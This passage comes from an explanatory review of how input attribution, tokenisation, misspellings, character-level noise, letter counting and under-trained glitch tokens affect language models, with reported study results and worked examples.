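Zhou and colleagues did not publish highlighted words, but their sensitivity measure is in effect an attribution score for "not". With Δ as the output and "indeed" as the neutral replacement, the occlusion score is

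φ<sub>not</sub> = Δ(with "not") − Δ(with "indeed")

which is positive in exactly those pairs that count as sensitive. In Mistral, "not" therefore has a score in the right direction in 95.1% of pairs, although the model answers only 45.2% of them correctly. Even if every correct answer came from a sensitive pair, that leaves 49.9% of all pairs in which "not" has the right kind of score and the answer is wrong. The same subtraction gives at least 38% for Qwen2.5, the best of the six models on negated prompts.

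A visible score on "not" does not show that a model handled the negation. In the example where Δ went from −5 to −1, "not" scores 4, which would make it one of the brightest words in the prompt, but the model still writes "frog". A score near zero is more informative because it means that replacing the word made hardly any difference, as in the toy model that ignored "not" in "not good". The score can reveal a model that ignores negation, but not one that responds to it and still gets the answer wrong. Running the pair and reading the answers reveals both failures.

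Attention weights can mislead in the opposite direction. Yoon and colleagues replaced the information that passes directly from the negation word to the last token with the corresponding information from the question without negation. This undid only 1.3% of the change in the model's preference between the two answers. The same kind of replacement undid 15% on the path from the negation word to phrases like "the capital of", and 22% on the path from those phrases to the last token. Looking only at what the last token attends to would miss most of the influence of "not", even in a model that handles the word correctly.

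In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) tracked the score on a negation word while repairing CheXagent, a system that matches chest X-rays to written descriptions. When asked for images with "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), CheXagent often returned images that showed fluid. They retrained two versions of the part that reads text. The first learned from matching images and descriptions, and the second also learned from descriptions and images of the opposite condition.

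| Version | Score on the negation token | Improvement in finding images for negated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.107 | |
| Retrained on matching pairs | 0.112 | about 10% |
| Retrained with opposites | 0.127 | nearly 15% |

Vu and Sheshappanavar take the rising score as a sign that the model had become better at understanding negation. The score ranks the three versions of the model in the same order as their success at finding images, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The sizes of the gains don't match well, since the first retraining accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in finding images but only a quarter of the increase in the score. It is also hard to know whether 0.107 and 0.127 really differ without a measure of how much the score varies between prompts. The test was small, with 70 images and 99 prompts about a single condition.

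The bigger difficulty for a developer who has only the highlights is that nothing indicates that 0.107 is too low. The original model's score looks like a problem only because the search results had already shown one. Because CheXagent compares text with images, its scores may also behave differently from those of a model that generates text.

### Negation inside a word

English also expresses negation with prefixes and suffixes, as in "unintended" and "effortless", and a tokeniser may split such words in the wrong place. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues examined 2,089 of these words in *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024). BERT's tokeniser splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", which keeps the prefix whole. GPT-4's splits it into "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama-2's into "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal". The best tokeniser in the study, used by Google's T5 models, kept the prefix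 or suffix as a separate token in only 75% of the words, and GPT-4's did so in 67%.

Splitting words incorrectly did surprisingly little harm. Models had to say whether a word contains negation, as "decentralize" does but "deserve" does not, because its "de" is not a negative prefix. After two solved examples, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the negated words and Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, recognised 86%. Both were right about more than 99% of the other words. Splitting a word correctly did not correlate significantly with classifying it correctly.

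Writing the words with a hyphen, as in "un-intended", raised Llama-2's score from 77% to 96% and Flan-T5's from 86% to 95%. The gains may come from better splits, but a hyphen also draws attention to the prefix. In addition, the researchers ran this test only on negated words, so a model that had just become more likely to answer "true" would have improved too.

Truong and colleagues then used integrated gradients to see which tokens Flan-T5 relied on. The scores were easy to interpret when the task was to label a word's sentiment. Negative prefixes scored high where they turned a neutral or positive root into a negative word. This helps explain why Flan-T5 too often labelled neutral words with such prefixes as negative, an error the researchers had already found by testing.

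The researchers saw no clear pattern in the attribution scores for the negation task, even though the model was right about most of the words. Anyone relying on the highlights here would have thought the model was failing at a task it could mostly do. This evidence comes from a handful of examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The scores may lack a pattern because a prefix's contribution depends on the rest of the word, which a single score per token cannot express. For example, "de" counts as negation in "decentralize" but not in "deserve". A test with invented words supports this explanation. When the researchers used hyphens to attach negative prefixes and suffixes to made-up words like "roagly", Flan-T5 recognised only 63% of the results as negated. Many of the errors involved prefixes such as "re" and "a", whose meaning depends on the word they are attached to.

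## Misspelled and unfamiliar words

Made-up words like "roagly" rarely appear outside experiments, but any model in public use will receive misspellings, slang and names that hardly occur in its training data. The harm these do depends partly on the tokeniser.

### From one "unknown" marker to pieces

A tokeniser that replaces every out-of-vocabulary word with the same marker can make opposite sentences identical. If neither "sublime" nor "execrable" is in the vocabulary, the model receives the same tokens for "The acting was sublime" and "The acting was execrable", so it has to give both the same answer. The tokeniser also replaces a common word with the marker if its misspelling isn't in the vocabulary. Attribution can't recover the original word, because it scores the marker that replaced it.

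Subword pieces preserve the spelling, but they may mean nothing by themselves. *More Than Words* (2021), a study of explanations for text classifiers, gives the example of "ailments", which becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents". None of these relates to illness, so the model must get the meaning from the combination. Splitting text into bytes instead makes the input longer, and in many scripts a single byte is only part of a character.

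Splitting also affects what a model writes. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models gave a string significantly more probability when it was a single token than when it was split, and that the gap grew during training. Most of the experiments used fairly small models trained only on English.

A small misspelling can change every token in a word because merges build on one another. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, "newest" is a single token after ten merges. The tokeniser joins "e" to "s", adds "t" and the end-of-word marker, and attaches the result to "new". In "newset", "e" no longer comes just before "s", so the first of these merges can't happen, nor can the later ones that depend on it. The word becomes "new", "s", "e", "t" and the end marker. "Nowest" becomes "n", "o", "w" and "est" with its end marker. Neither misspelling contains the token for "newest",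 so the model can't directly use what it learned about that token.

Large tokenisers depend on intermediate merges in the same way. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted the rule that produces "rastructure" from the tokeniser of Qwen3.8-27B. "Infrastructure" then split into three tokens, and the model no longer passed a check in which it had to repeat the word, spell it and count its characters. Deleting many such rules at once made Qwen3.8-27B fail on 6.5% of the tokens it had previously handled correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B on 9.7%.

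### Reading words in unusual pieces

A misspelling changes both a word's letters and how the tokenizer splits it. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the split alone. It kept the text the same but split it in ways the models had not seen in training, such as "c" and "at" instead of "cat", and compared scores on 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% when the text was split into single letters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

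Some non-standard splits even helped. Llama's tokeniser normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The tolerance is weaker in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested random splits in 27 languages. On average, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokeniser already cut into more pieces. Retraining the models on text split in several ways reduced the losses, and doing this with English text alone also helped in other languages.

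*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested how models read such text by giving them questions with each letter as a separate token. At each letter and layer, it listed the five tokens that best matched the model's internal state. In Gemma-2-9B, these lists included about 96% of the tokens the text would normally have had, so the model was evidently rebuilding words from their letters. Removing the rebuilt words from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, but removing them from late layers made little difference, presumably because the model had already used them.

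Rebuilding words does not fully explain the tolerance, though. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 51% to 55% of the normal tokens, yet its accuracy fell by 2 to 9 percentage points, about as little as Gemma's. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% but lost over 30 points. Qwen may represent the words in a form that the test does not detect.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) found that OLMo-2 gradually learned the necessary understanding of bytes during training. Instruction training also matters. Zheng and colleagues found that base models answered letter-by-letter prompts with nonsense such as "Yoou" and "haviin", while versions trained as assistants mostly wrote normally. Yet the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B repeated oddly split words correctly at similar rates, both over 90%. Neither could reliably tell a correctly spelled word in unusual pieces from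 a misspelling. The researchers suggest that both versions treat the prompt as full of typos, but only the base model continues in the same style.

### Noise after every character

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested a much harsher change in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to stop people from cheating in online exams by pasting questions into a chatbot, so they inserted invisible characters after every visible one. The question looks normal on screen, but with one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens, three of them noise. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one, two or three insertions per character.

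| Model | Clean text | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The added noise caused most of the drop in accuracy. When the same problems were split into single letters with nothing added, Llama-3.1-70B still got 88.3% right and Qwen3-30B, with reasoning off, got 91.4%. Splitting alone greatly reduced accuracy only in very small models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

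The way the tokeniser handled the noise also affected accuracy. When the researchers inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. The tokeniser had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, which hid the original letter inside a different token. When the researchers forced every character to be its own token, accuracy was no longer lower with one "A" than with two.

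Some models first wrote out a clean copy of the problem, which seemed to help. With reasoning off and one insertion per character, 22.4% of Qwen3-30B's answers began with a correct copy, and 93% of these answers were right. Answers with a faulty copy were right 28% of the time, and answers without a copy 33%. This gap may partly reflect that the model could already read the problems it copied correctly. But when the prompt included one example of such copying, 87.5% of answers had a correct copy and overall accuracy rose to 78.8%. So copying probably helps, although the example also showed the model what kind of noise to expect. Adding an example to the prompt also raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy, from 10.0% to 50.8%.

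The models wrote these copies in whole words, even when the example showed them letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers had already recovered much of the text, without following an explicit rule like "skip every second character". Such a rule would also work equally well on long texts, but adding a long, irrelevant introduction to the noisy problems cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%.

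Ordinary typos do far less harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typing errors on real keyboard layouts, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and tested 18 open models in 12 languages. With typos in 10% of words, average scores fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. Gemma's scores rose slightly in English but fell by 11.9% in Russian, so a developer who tested only English would have missed the problem. The simulation added no typos to numbers or task instructions, where they could do more harm.

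### One word, several scores

When a tokeniser splits a word, an attribution method scores each piece separately, and someone has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a classifier labels "Dissapointing and slow" as a complaint, and the tokeniser cuts the misspelled word into "Diss", "apoint" and "ing". This split and the scores below are made up.

| Word | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Largest | Average |
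|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dissapointing" | 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| "slow" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The misspelled word ranks first when its pieces' scores are summed and second by the other two measures. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the pieces' SHAP scores, so the word scores add up to the same total as the piece scores. *More Than Words* averages them, which can make a word look less important just because the tokeniser split it into more pieces. The scores of individual pieces may also be worth examining. *DePass* (2025), which introduces another attribution method, suggests that a high score on one piece can show that it triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

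The choice doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with the sum and the largest score, though it combined scores across the tokens of whole examples in a prompt rather than the pieces of a word.

When a typo splits a word into more tokens, the sum of their Shapley values can differ from the original word's value, even if the model uses the word in the same way. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. If each word is one token, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If a typo splits the first word into two tokens and the model needs all three tokens to output 1, each token gets 1/3. The misspelled word's total is then 2/3, so it looks twice as important as the other word, although the model still needs both words.

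Removing the pieces only together, as a single unit, restores the equal scores. Captum, a software library for attribution, lets users define such units. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) mentions a tokeniser that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Removing only "sp" would leave a different English word, so the score would partly measure the effect of "ending". *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, in speech models, editing whole words gave much more reliable scores than combining scores for smaller units. *The Query Channel* (2026) uses information theory to argue that very fine splits may also limit how faithfully masking methods can recover each token's score.

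### When the edited text is itself unfamiliar

Removing a whole word still leaves a gap that may never have appeared in the model's training data. The change in output then combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of unfamiliar text. If blanking "slow" lowers the score for "complaint" by 0.3 and blanking "and" lowers it by 0.2, much of the first drop may come from the gap itself. Misspellings make this harder to judge because the text is already unusual, and blanking the misspelled word might make it more familiar.

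The tests of faithfulness that remove words have the same problem. A gentler test from 2024 uses each token's attribution, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. It zeroes the embeddings of the others and measures how far the model's predictions move. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this test favours methods that assign high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores therefore did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089.

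Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction π of the *m* tokens:

(1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> = π

For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.16 keep 40% of the tokens on average. With α = 1/2, they become 0.8 and 0.4, which keep 60% without changing the order. The comparison of methods covered values of π from 5% to 95% and used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

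After this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models. On comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the words scored as important, they still beat at least two established methods on each model. Either those methods were poor at finding the words that mattered, or the test could not detect that they had found them. The correction makes comparisons fairer by controlling how much text remains, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from real text.

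In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) of Guide Labs, a company that builds models designed to be interpretable, propose changing the model instead. One of their conditions for a faithful attribution, which they call validity, is that the model was trained on the kind of edit the explanation uses. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked. A masked token is therefore a normal input for it, and a token's score is the drop in the output's logit when that token is masked.

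This answers the objection more directly than a fairer test does, but the developer has to train or retrain the model that way. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. BERT meets the condition only in part, because although it also learned by filling in missing words, a classifier built on it then usually learns its task from complete sentences.

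A model that has learned to fill gaps can often guess the hidden token, so even a familiar mask affects what the score means. If the mask covers only "apoint" in "Dissapointing", the model may be able to recover the word from the other two pieces. The masked piece would then get a low score even if the model's verdict depended on the word. Masking all three pieces avoids this, but the score still measures only what the word adds to what the model can guess from the rest of the sentence.

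### Finding spelling failures

A developer who suspects that a misspelling caused an error can test this by correcting the spelling and running the model again. The two inputs form a minimal pair, so the difference between their outputs is the effect of the misspelling. Highlighting words by attribution score doesn't show this effect, because "dissapointing" should score high in a complaint whether or not the typo made any difference.

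The studies of typos and noise by Zhao and colleagues and by Zhuo and colleagues found failures by comparing accuracy on altered and unaltered text, without input attribution. Truong and colleagues made limited use of attribution in their work on negative prefixes. They compared the attribution scores for the pieces of several negated words and concluded that Flan-T5 could combine the pieces even when the tokeniser had split a word badly. This helps explain why bad splits did little harm there, but the analysis did not reveal a new failure.

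## Counting letters inside words

A model that reads a misspelled word correctly may still be unable to count its letters. The best-known example is "strawberry", in which chatbots often counted two r's instead of three.

### Why the letters are hidden, and why that isn't fatal

A tokeniser might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three token numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two r's. With a space in front, the whole word may be a single token. The model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text, for example from places where someone spells a word out.

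Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that this doesn't make exact counting impossible. Every letter of a word belongs to exactly one token, so the counts add up:

*c*<sub>r</sub>("strawberry") = *c*<sub>r</sub>("str") + *c*<sub>r</sub>("aw") + *c*<sub>r</sub>("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. For LLaMA3-8B, with 128,256 tokens and 26 letters, the table would have about 3.3 million entries, which is small for a model with eight billion weights. Tokenisation therefore makes counting harder but not impossible. This does not show whether training produces such a table or teaches the model to add its entries. Boman proposes experiments, such as giving a model the same word split into tokens in different ways, but reports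 none.

### What the errors depend on

In CharBench, Uzan and Pinter asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, about strings of 4 to 10 characters and told them to reply only with a number. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time. The table shows how strongly correct answers correlated with three properties of the string. A negative correlation means errors became more common as the property increased.

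| Property | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.307 | −0.340 |
| Length of the string | −0.209 | −0.099 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.009 |

Accuracy depended most on the true count and hardly at all on the number of tokens. But the models also tended to undercount, so part of this result may come from a preference for small numbers. If a model always answered "1", its accuracy would have a strong negative correlation with the true count, even though it counted nothing. Every string also reached the models as tokens, so the comparison can't show how well they would have done without tokenization.

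Tokens had a clearer effect when the model had to locate a letter. GPT-4o found the first occurrence of a letter only 64.7% of the time, and its errors correlated most with the length of the token containing that letter (−0.245). This makes sense because counting requires only a total for each token, while finding a position requires the order of the letters inside it.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, attribute more of the errors to tokenisation. They asked eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to count the letters in words. Without written reasoning or solved examples, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token English words to 46.2% for those with six or more tokens. Gemma4-31B, for example, counted 11 letters in the 10-letter word "undeclared", which its tokeniser splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

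Single-token words were the easiest, even though they hide their letters most completely. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and this comparison did not control for length. Comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths is more informative, because the random strings had only 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for the words. Across five tasks on short strings and one on long documents, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. Packing many letters into one token therefore seems to make these tasks harder, but usually by too little to detect.

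### Where the letters appear in the network

Many models can spell a word but fail at other questions about its letters. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed four models with about seven billion parameters a few solved examples, then asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B, whose vocabulary is much smaller, spelled 58.9%.

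Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict each letter from the model's internal states. In the three models with large vocabularies, probes given only the embedding identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did worse on each later letter. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on the later letters jumped about 45% of the way through the network and was almost perfect by the end. In three of the four models, the jump came at the layer that attended most to the word being spelled.

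The jump may not mark the point at which a model could start counting. The probes read the state just before the model wrote each letter, when the earlier letters were already in the text. After "t o k", the next letter is fairly easy to guess, and the last layers of any model contain information about the token it is about to write.

Hiraoka and Inui also applied integrated gradients, an attribution method, to single neurons, with a baseline of zero and the probability of the right letter as the output. The neurons that scored highest across many words were mostly in the middle layers and near the end. Switching off the 100 most influential neurons for a given letter position did little harm for the first two letters but considerably more from the third onwards. Attribution therefore found neurons that matter for spelling, though a comparison with 100 random neurons would have strengthened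 the evidence.

### Counts that are present but unused

When a model spells out a word, each letter becomes its own token, which later steps can read. A model that has to answer immediately can't use this help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied this harder case in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with two to nine billion parameters. The study used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would give 33% accuracy.

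The base models scored close to 33%. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. The versions trained as assistants scored around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2". Larger models were no better. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, had scored 71.7% on letter counts in CharBench, but CharBench balanced its strings by length rather than by count. A letter that occurs in a short word usually occurs once, so "1" is probably a good guess there.

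To see whether the models represented the count internally, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and layer, using different words for training and testing. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens were over 90% accurate in the early layers, and probes on a word's last token stayed above 80%. At the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, accuracy was below 80%. The probes could recover the right count even when the model's answer was wrong. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

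Using different words for training and testing prevents a probe from memorising answers, but it can still rely on clues such as word length. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when testing 16 open-weight models in *Character Information in Language Models*. Words that contain the same letter three times must be fairly long, so length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always choosing the most common answer. In their first test, probes beat such simple predictions in only 2 of the 16 models. They then rebuilt the test so that length, the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer revealed the answer, and probes beat the simple predictions in 14 models.

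This supports the claim that most models hold some information about the count, but it makes a figure like 80% hard to interpret. Datta and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of words for each count, so word length probably revealed some of the answers. On the rebuilt test, the probes were only about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers when the models were given three solved examples. Even this gap may overstate how much information the models fail to use, since a probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples.

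### Whether late layers suppress the count

Datta and colleagues next looked for the place where the right answer loses. They took about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly, used the logit lens to read off probabilities at each layer, and tracked

Δ<sub>p</sub> = *P*(model's answer) − *P*(right answer)

The gap widened mostly at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the final layer added about 9 percentage points and the MLP after it added about 8. The MLP one layer earlier added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the effect came from the final layer's MLP, which added 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call these components a negative circuit, meaning that they suppress a correct signal from earlier layers.

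A widening gap is weak evidence of suppression. The model got these prompts wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the last layer. Suppose an early layer gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.02 and the right one 0.01, and the last layer raises these to 0.60 and 0.30. Δ<sub>p</sub> grows from 0.01 to 0.30, although the right answer has become 30 times as probable. The wrong answer is still twice as probable as the right one, so the difference between their logits hasn't changed.

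The study's only intervention was activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. For example, the model first processes "The number of a's in apple is", where the answer is 1, and then "The number of a's in ada is", where it is 2. The researchers run the second prompt again with one internal state replaced by its counterpart from the first, and measure how far the model moves back towards "1":

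restored share = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>ada</sub>) / (Δ<sub>apple</sub> − Δ<sub>ada</sub>)

Δ is the logit of "1" minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. If Δ is 2 for "apple", −1 for "ada" and 0.5 after patching, replacing the state restored half the difference.

The researchers found small effects, mostly under 5%, across many layers, but no attention head that specialised in carrying the count to the end of the prompt. One head in Qwen's final layer had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which is consistent with suppression. However, the researchers patched only pairs in which the model already favoured the right answer to the first prompt. For a model that nearly always answers "1", these pairs probably mostly used words for which "1" happened to be right, so the results provide little evidence about its errors.

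A more direct test would be to switch off the suspected parts and see whether the model counts better, as Zhou and colleagues did for late attention and negation. Datta and colleagues did not try this and leave repairs to future work. Their study shows that these small models fail at counting. Together with the results of Acharya and colleagues, it also makes a fairly good case that some of the needed information is present, but late suppression is still a hypothesis.

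### What highlighted tokens could show

Datta and colleagues attributed answers to parts of the model, not to the input. Highlighting input tokens might have helped more than one would expect, because the counts add up across tokens. If the output is the model's expected count (the average of its possible answers, weighted by probability), the Shapley values in "strawberry" for a perfect counter with a blank baseline would be 1 for "str", 0 for "aw" and 2 for "berry". If a model treated "berry" as having one "r", that token would score 1, and a developer could spot the fault because the right score is known in advance.

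Input attribution can help locate a miscounted letter only when the tokeniser splits the word. If "strawberry" is a single token, it gets the whole score, and the model's answer of 2 doesn't show which "r" it missed. No input attribution method can score the separate letters, because they are not inputs. Writing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y" would give each letter a score, but it would also make the task easier, so the scores might not explain the original error.

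Highlights could have revealed a model that always answers "1". Every part of the word would score close to zero, a sign that the answer doesn't depend on the word. But asking about five or six different words would reveal the same thing with less effort.

### Letter counting in current models

Nobody seems to have published letter-counting scores for the frontier models of late 2026, with or without written reasoning. The closest measurements come from older or smaller models that answered without reasoning.

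| Model | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, 2–9 billion parameters | Letter counts, balanced over 1 to 3 | about 33% |
| The same models trained as assistants | Letter counts, balanced over 1 to 3 | about 40% |
| GPT-4o | Letter counts in CharBench | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Number of letters in a word or random string, after four examples | 95.8% |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Within one family, larger models seem to score higher. Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters and 88.0% with 9 billion on the same task as the 27-billion version.

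Counting itself probably isn't what limits the larger models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a counting capacity of 618 for Claude Opus 4.6 when it answers immediately and 622 when it reasons first, compared with 48 for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. GPT-5.4 scored 208 without reasoning and 174 with it. The probe measures counting in general and does not test whether a model knows the letters in a word.

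The strawberry question is no longer a good test. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models answer it correctly, possibly because developers trained them on it. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made errors on variants with misspelled or made-up words. Gemini gave a wrong answer to one that added an extra "r" to "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis. These were a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often the models made such errors.

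The evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning helps models count letters, although it should help by letting them spell the word first. On words of six or more tokens, Larni and colleagues measured 75% accuracy among models tested with reasoning and 46.2% among those tested without it. However, the two groups contained different models, and the smallest ones ran only without reasoning. On a related task, recognising palindromes, reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four solved examples.

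A model that can run code can avoid the problem. As Uzan and Pinter note, a letter count is a single command in Python, so the model only has to copy the word correctly. But a product may not use the tools or stronger models available to it. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but still said it has three e's. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode ran an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could have passed the question to a stronger one but did not. Testing only the company's best model would have missed this error.

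## Tokens the model never learned

Models miscount the letters even in common words, and there are some tokens they can't even repeat. These glitch tokens are in the vocabulary but barely appeared in the training text. They became widely known in February 2023 through " SolidGoldMagikarp", which starts with a space.

### How the tokens came to notice

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across faulty tokens by accident while developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. They clustered the embeddings of GPT models' 50,257 tokens to see how they group together, and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many were among the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings.

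When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT wrote "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and an older GPT-3 model answered some of these requests with insults. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the older model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand it failed on, in lists of 50. ChatGPT also failed to repeat 374 of them. It had only completed 241 of these to familiar words, such as "bsite" to "website". Rumbelow and Watkins called the other 133, about 0.26% of the vocabulary, "truly weird". By 14 February, ChatGPT appeared to have been patched.

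### Why some tokens stay untrained

Developers build the tokeniser first, often from different text than they use to train the model. In the LessWrong comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers worked out that several of the strange tokens probably came from the usernames of people on a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. Some had posted tens of thousands of times, so their names were frequent enough to become tokens. The developers then probably filtered out comments that contained only a number, so the names hardly ever appeared in the model's training text.

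Merges also left behind partial strings, such as "safeguar", which added to the problem. " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090, so the tokeniser built the shorter string just before the full username and then rarely used it.

A token that never occurs in the training text keeps its random starting row in the input table, apart from any general shrinking of the weights. The output table is different, because every training step adjusts the row of every token:

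Δ*w*<sub>t</sub> = −η (*p*<sub>t</sub> − *y*<sub>t</sub>) *h*

Here *h* is the model's final vector, *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability it gives token *t*, η is the size of the step, and *y*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if *t* is the right next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, *y*<sub>t</sub> is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from *h*. The rows for all such tokens get nearly the same pushes, so they end up close together.

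GPT-2 uses a single table for input and output embeddings, so the pushes also move its input embeddings. One commenter therefore suspected that the clusters occurred only in GPT-2. But Rumbelow and Watkins also found the strange tokens near the average embedding in GPT-J, which has separate tables, according to another commenter. In GPT-J, the tokens' rows may be close together because training hardly moved them.

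### Finding them in the weights

Untrained tokens leave traces in both tables, so a developer can look for them without running the model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this into a procedure with three steps:

1. Inspect the tokeniser and set aside special tokens and tokens that ordinary text can never produce.
2. Give each remaining token a score based on the weights. If the model has separate tables, the score is the length of the token's input embedding, since untrained ones tend to be short. If it has one shared table, the score measures how closely the token's row resembles those of tokens known to be unused.
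3. Take the 2% of tokens that look least trained and prompt the model to repeat them.

The last step confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained, depending on the model. That is 5% to 50% of the tokens tested, so the weights narrow the search a great deal but don't reliably identify which tokens will cause failures. The procedure also can't find a glitch token outside the 2% of the vocabulary it tests.

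Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed only the output table. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites the table as a set of directions, each with a strength *S*<sub>k</sub>. If *U*<sub>vk</sub> is token *v*'s share in direction *k*, the token's score is

WPS(*v*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *S*<sub>k</sub> |*U*<sub>vk</sub>|

Tokens more than two standard deviations below the average count as candidates. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had 9,819 (4.88% of its vocabulary), Gemma-2-2B had 5,543 (2.17%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B had 5,885 (3.87%).

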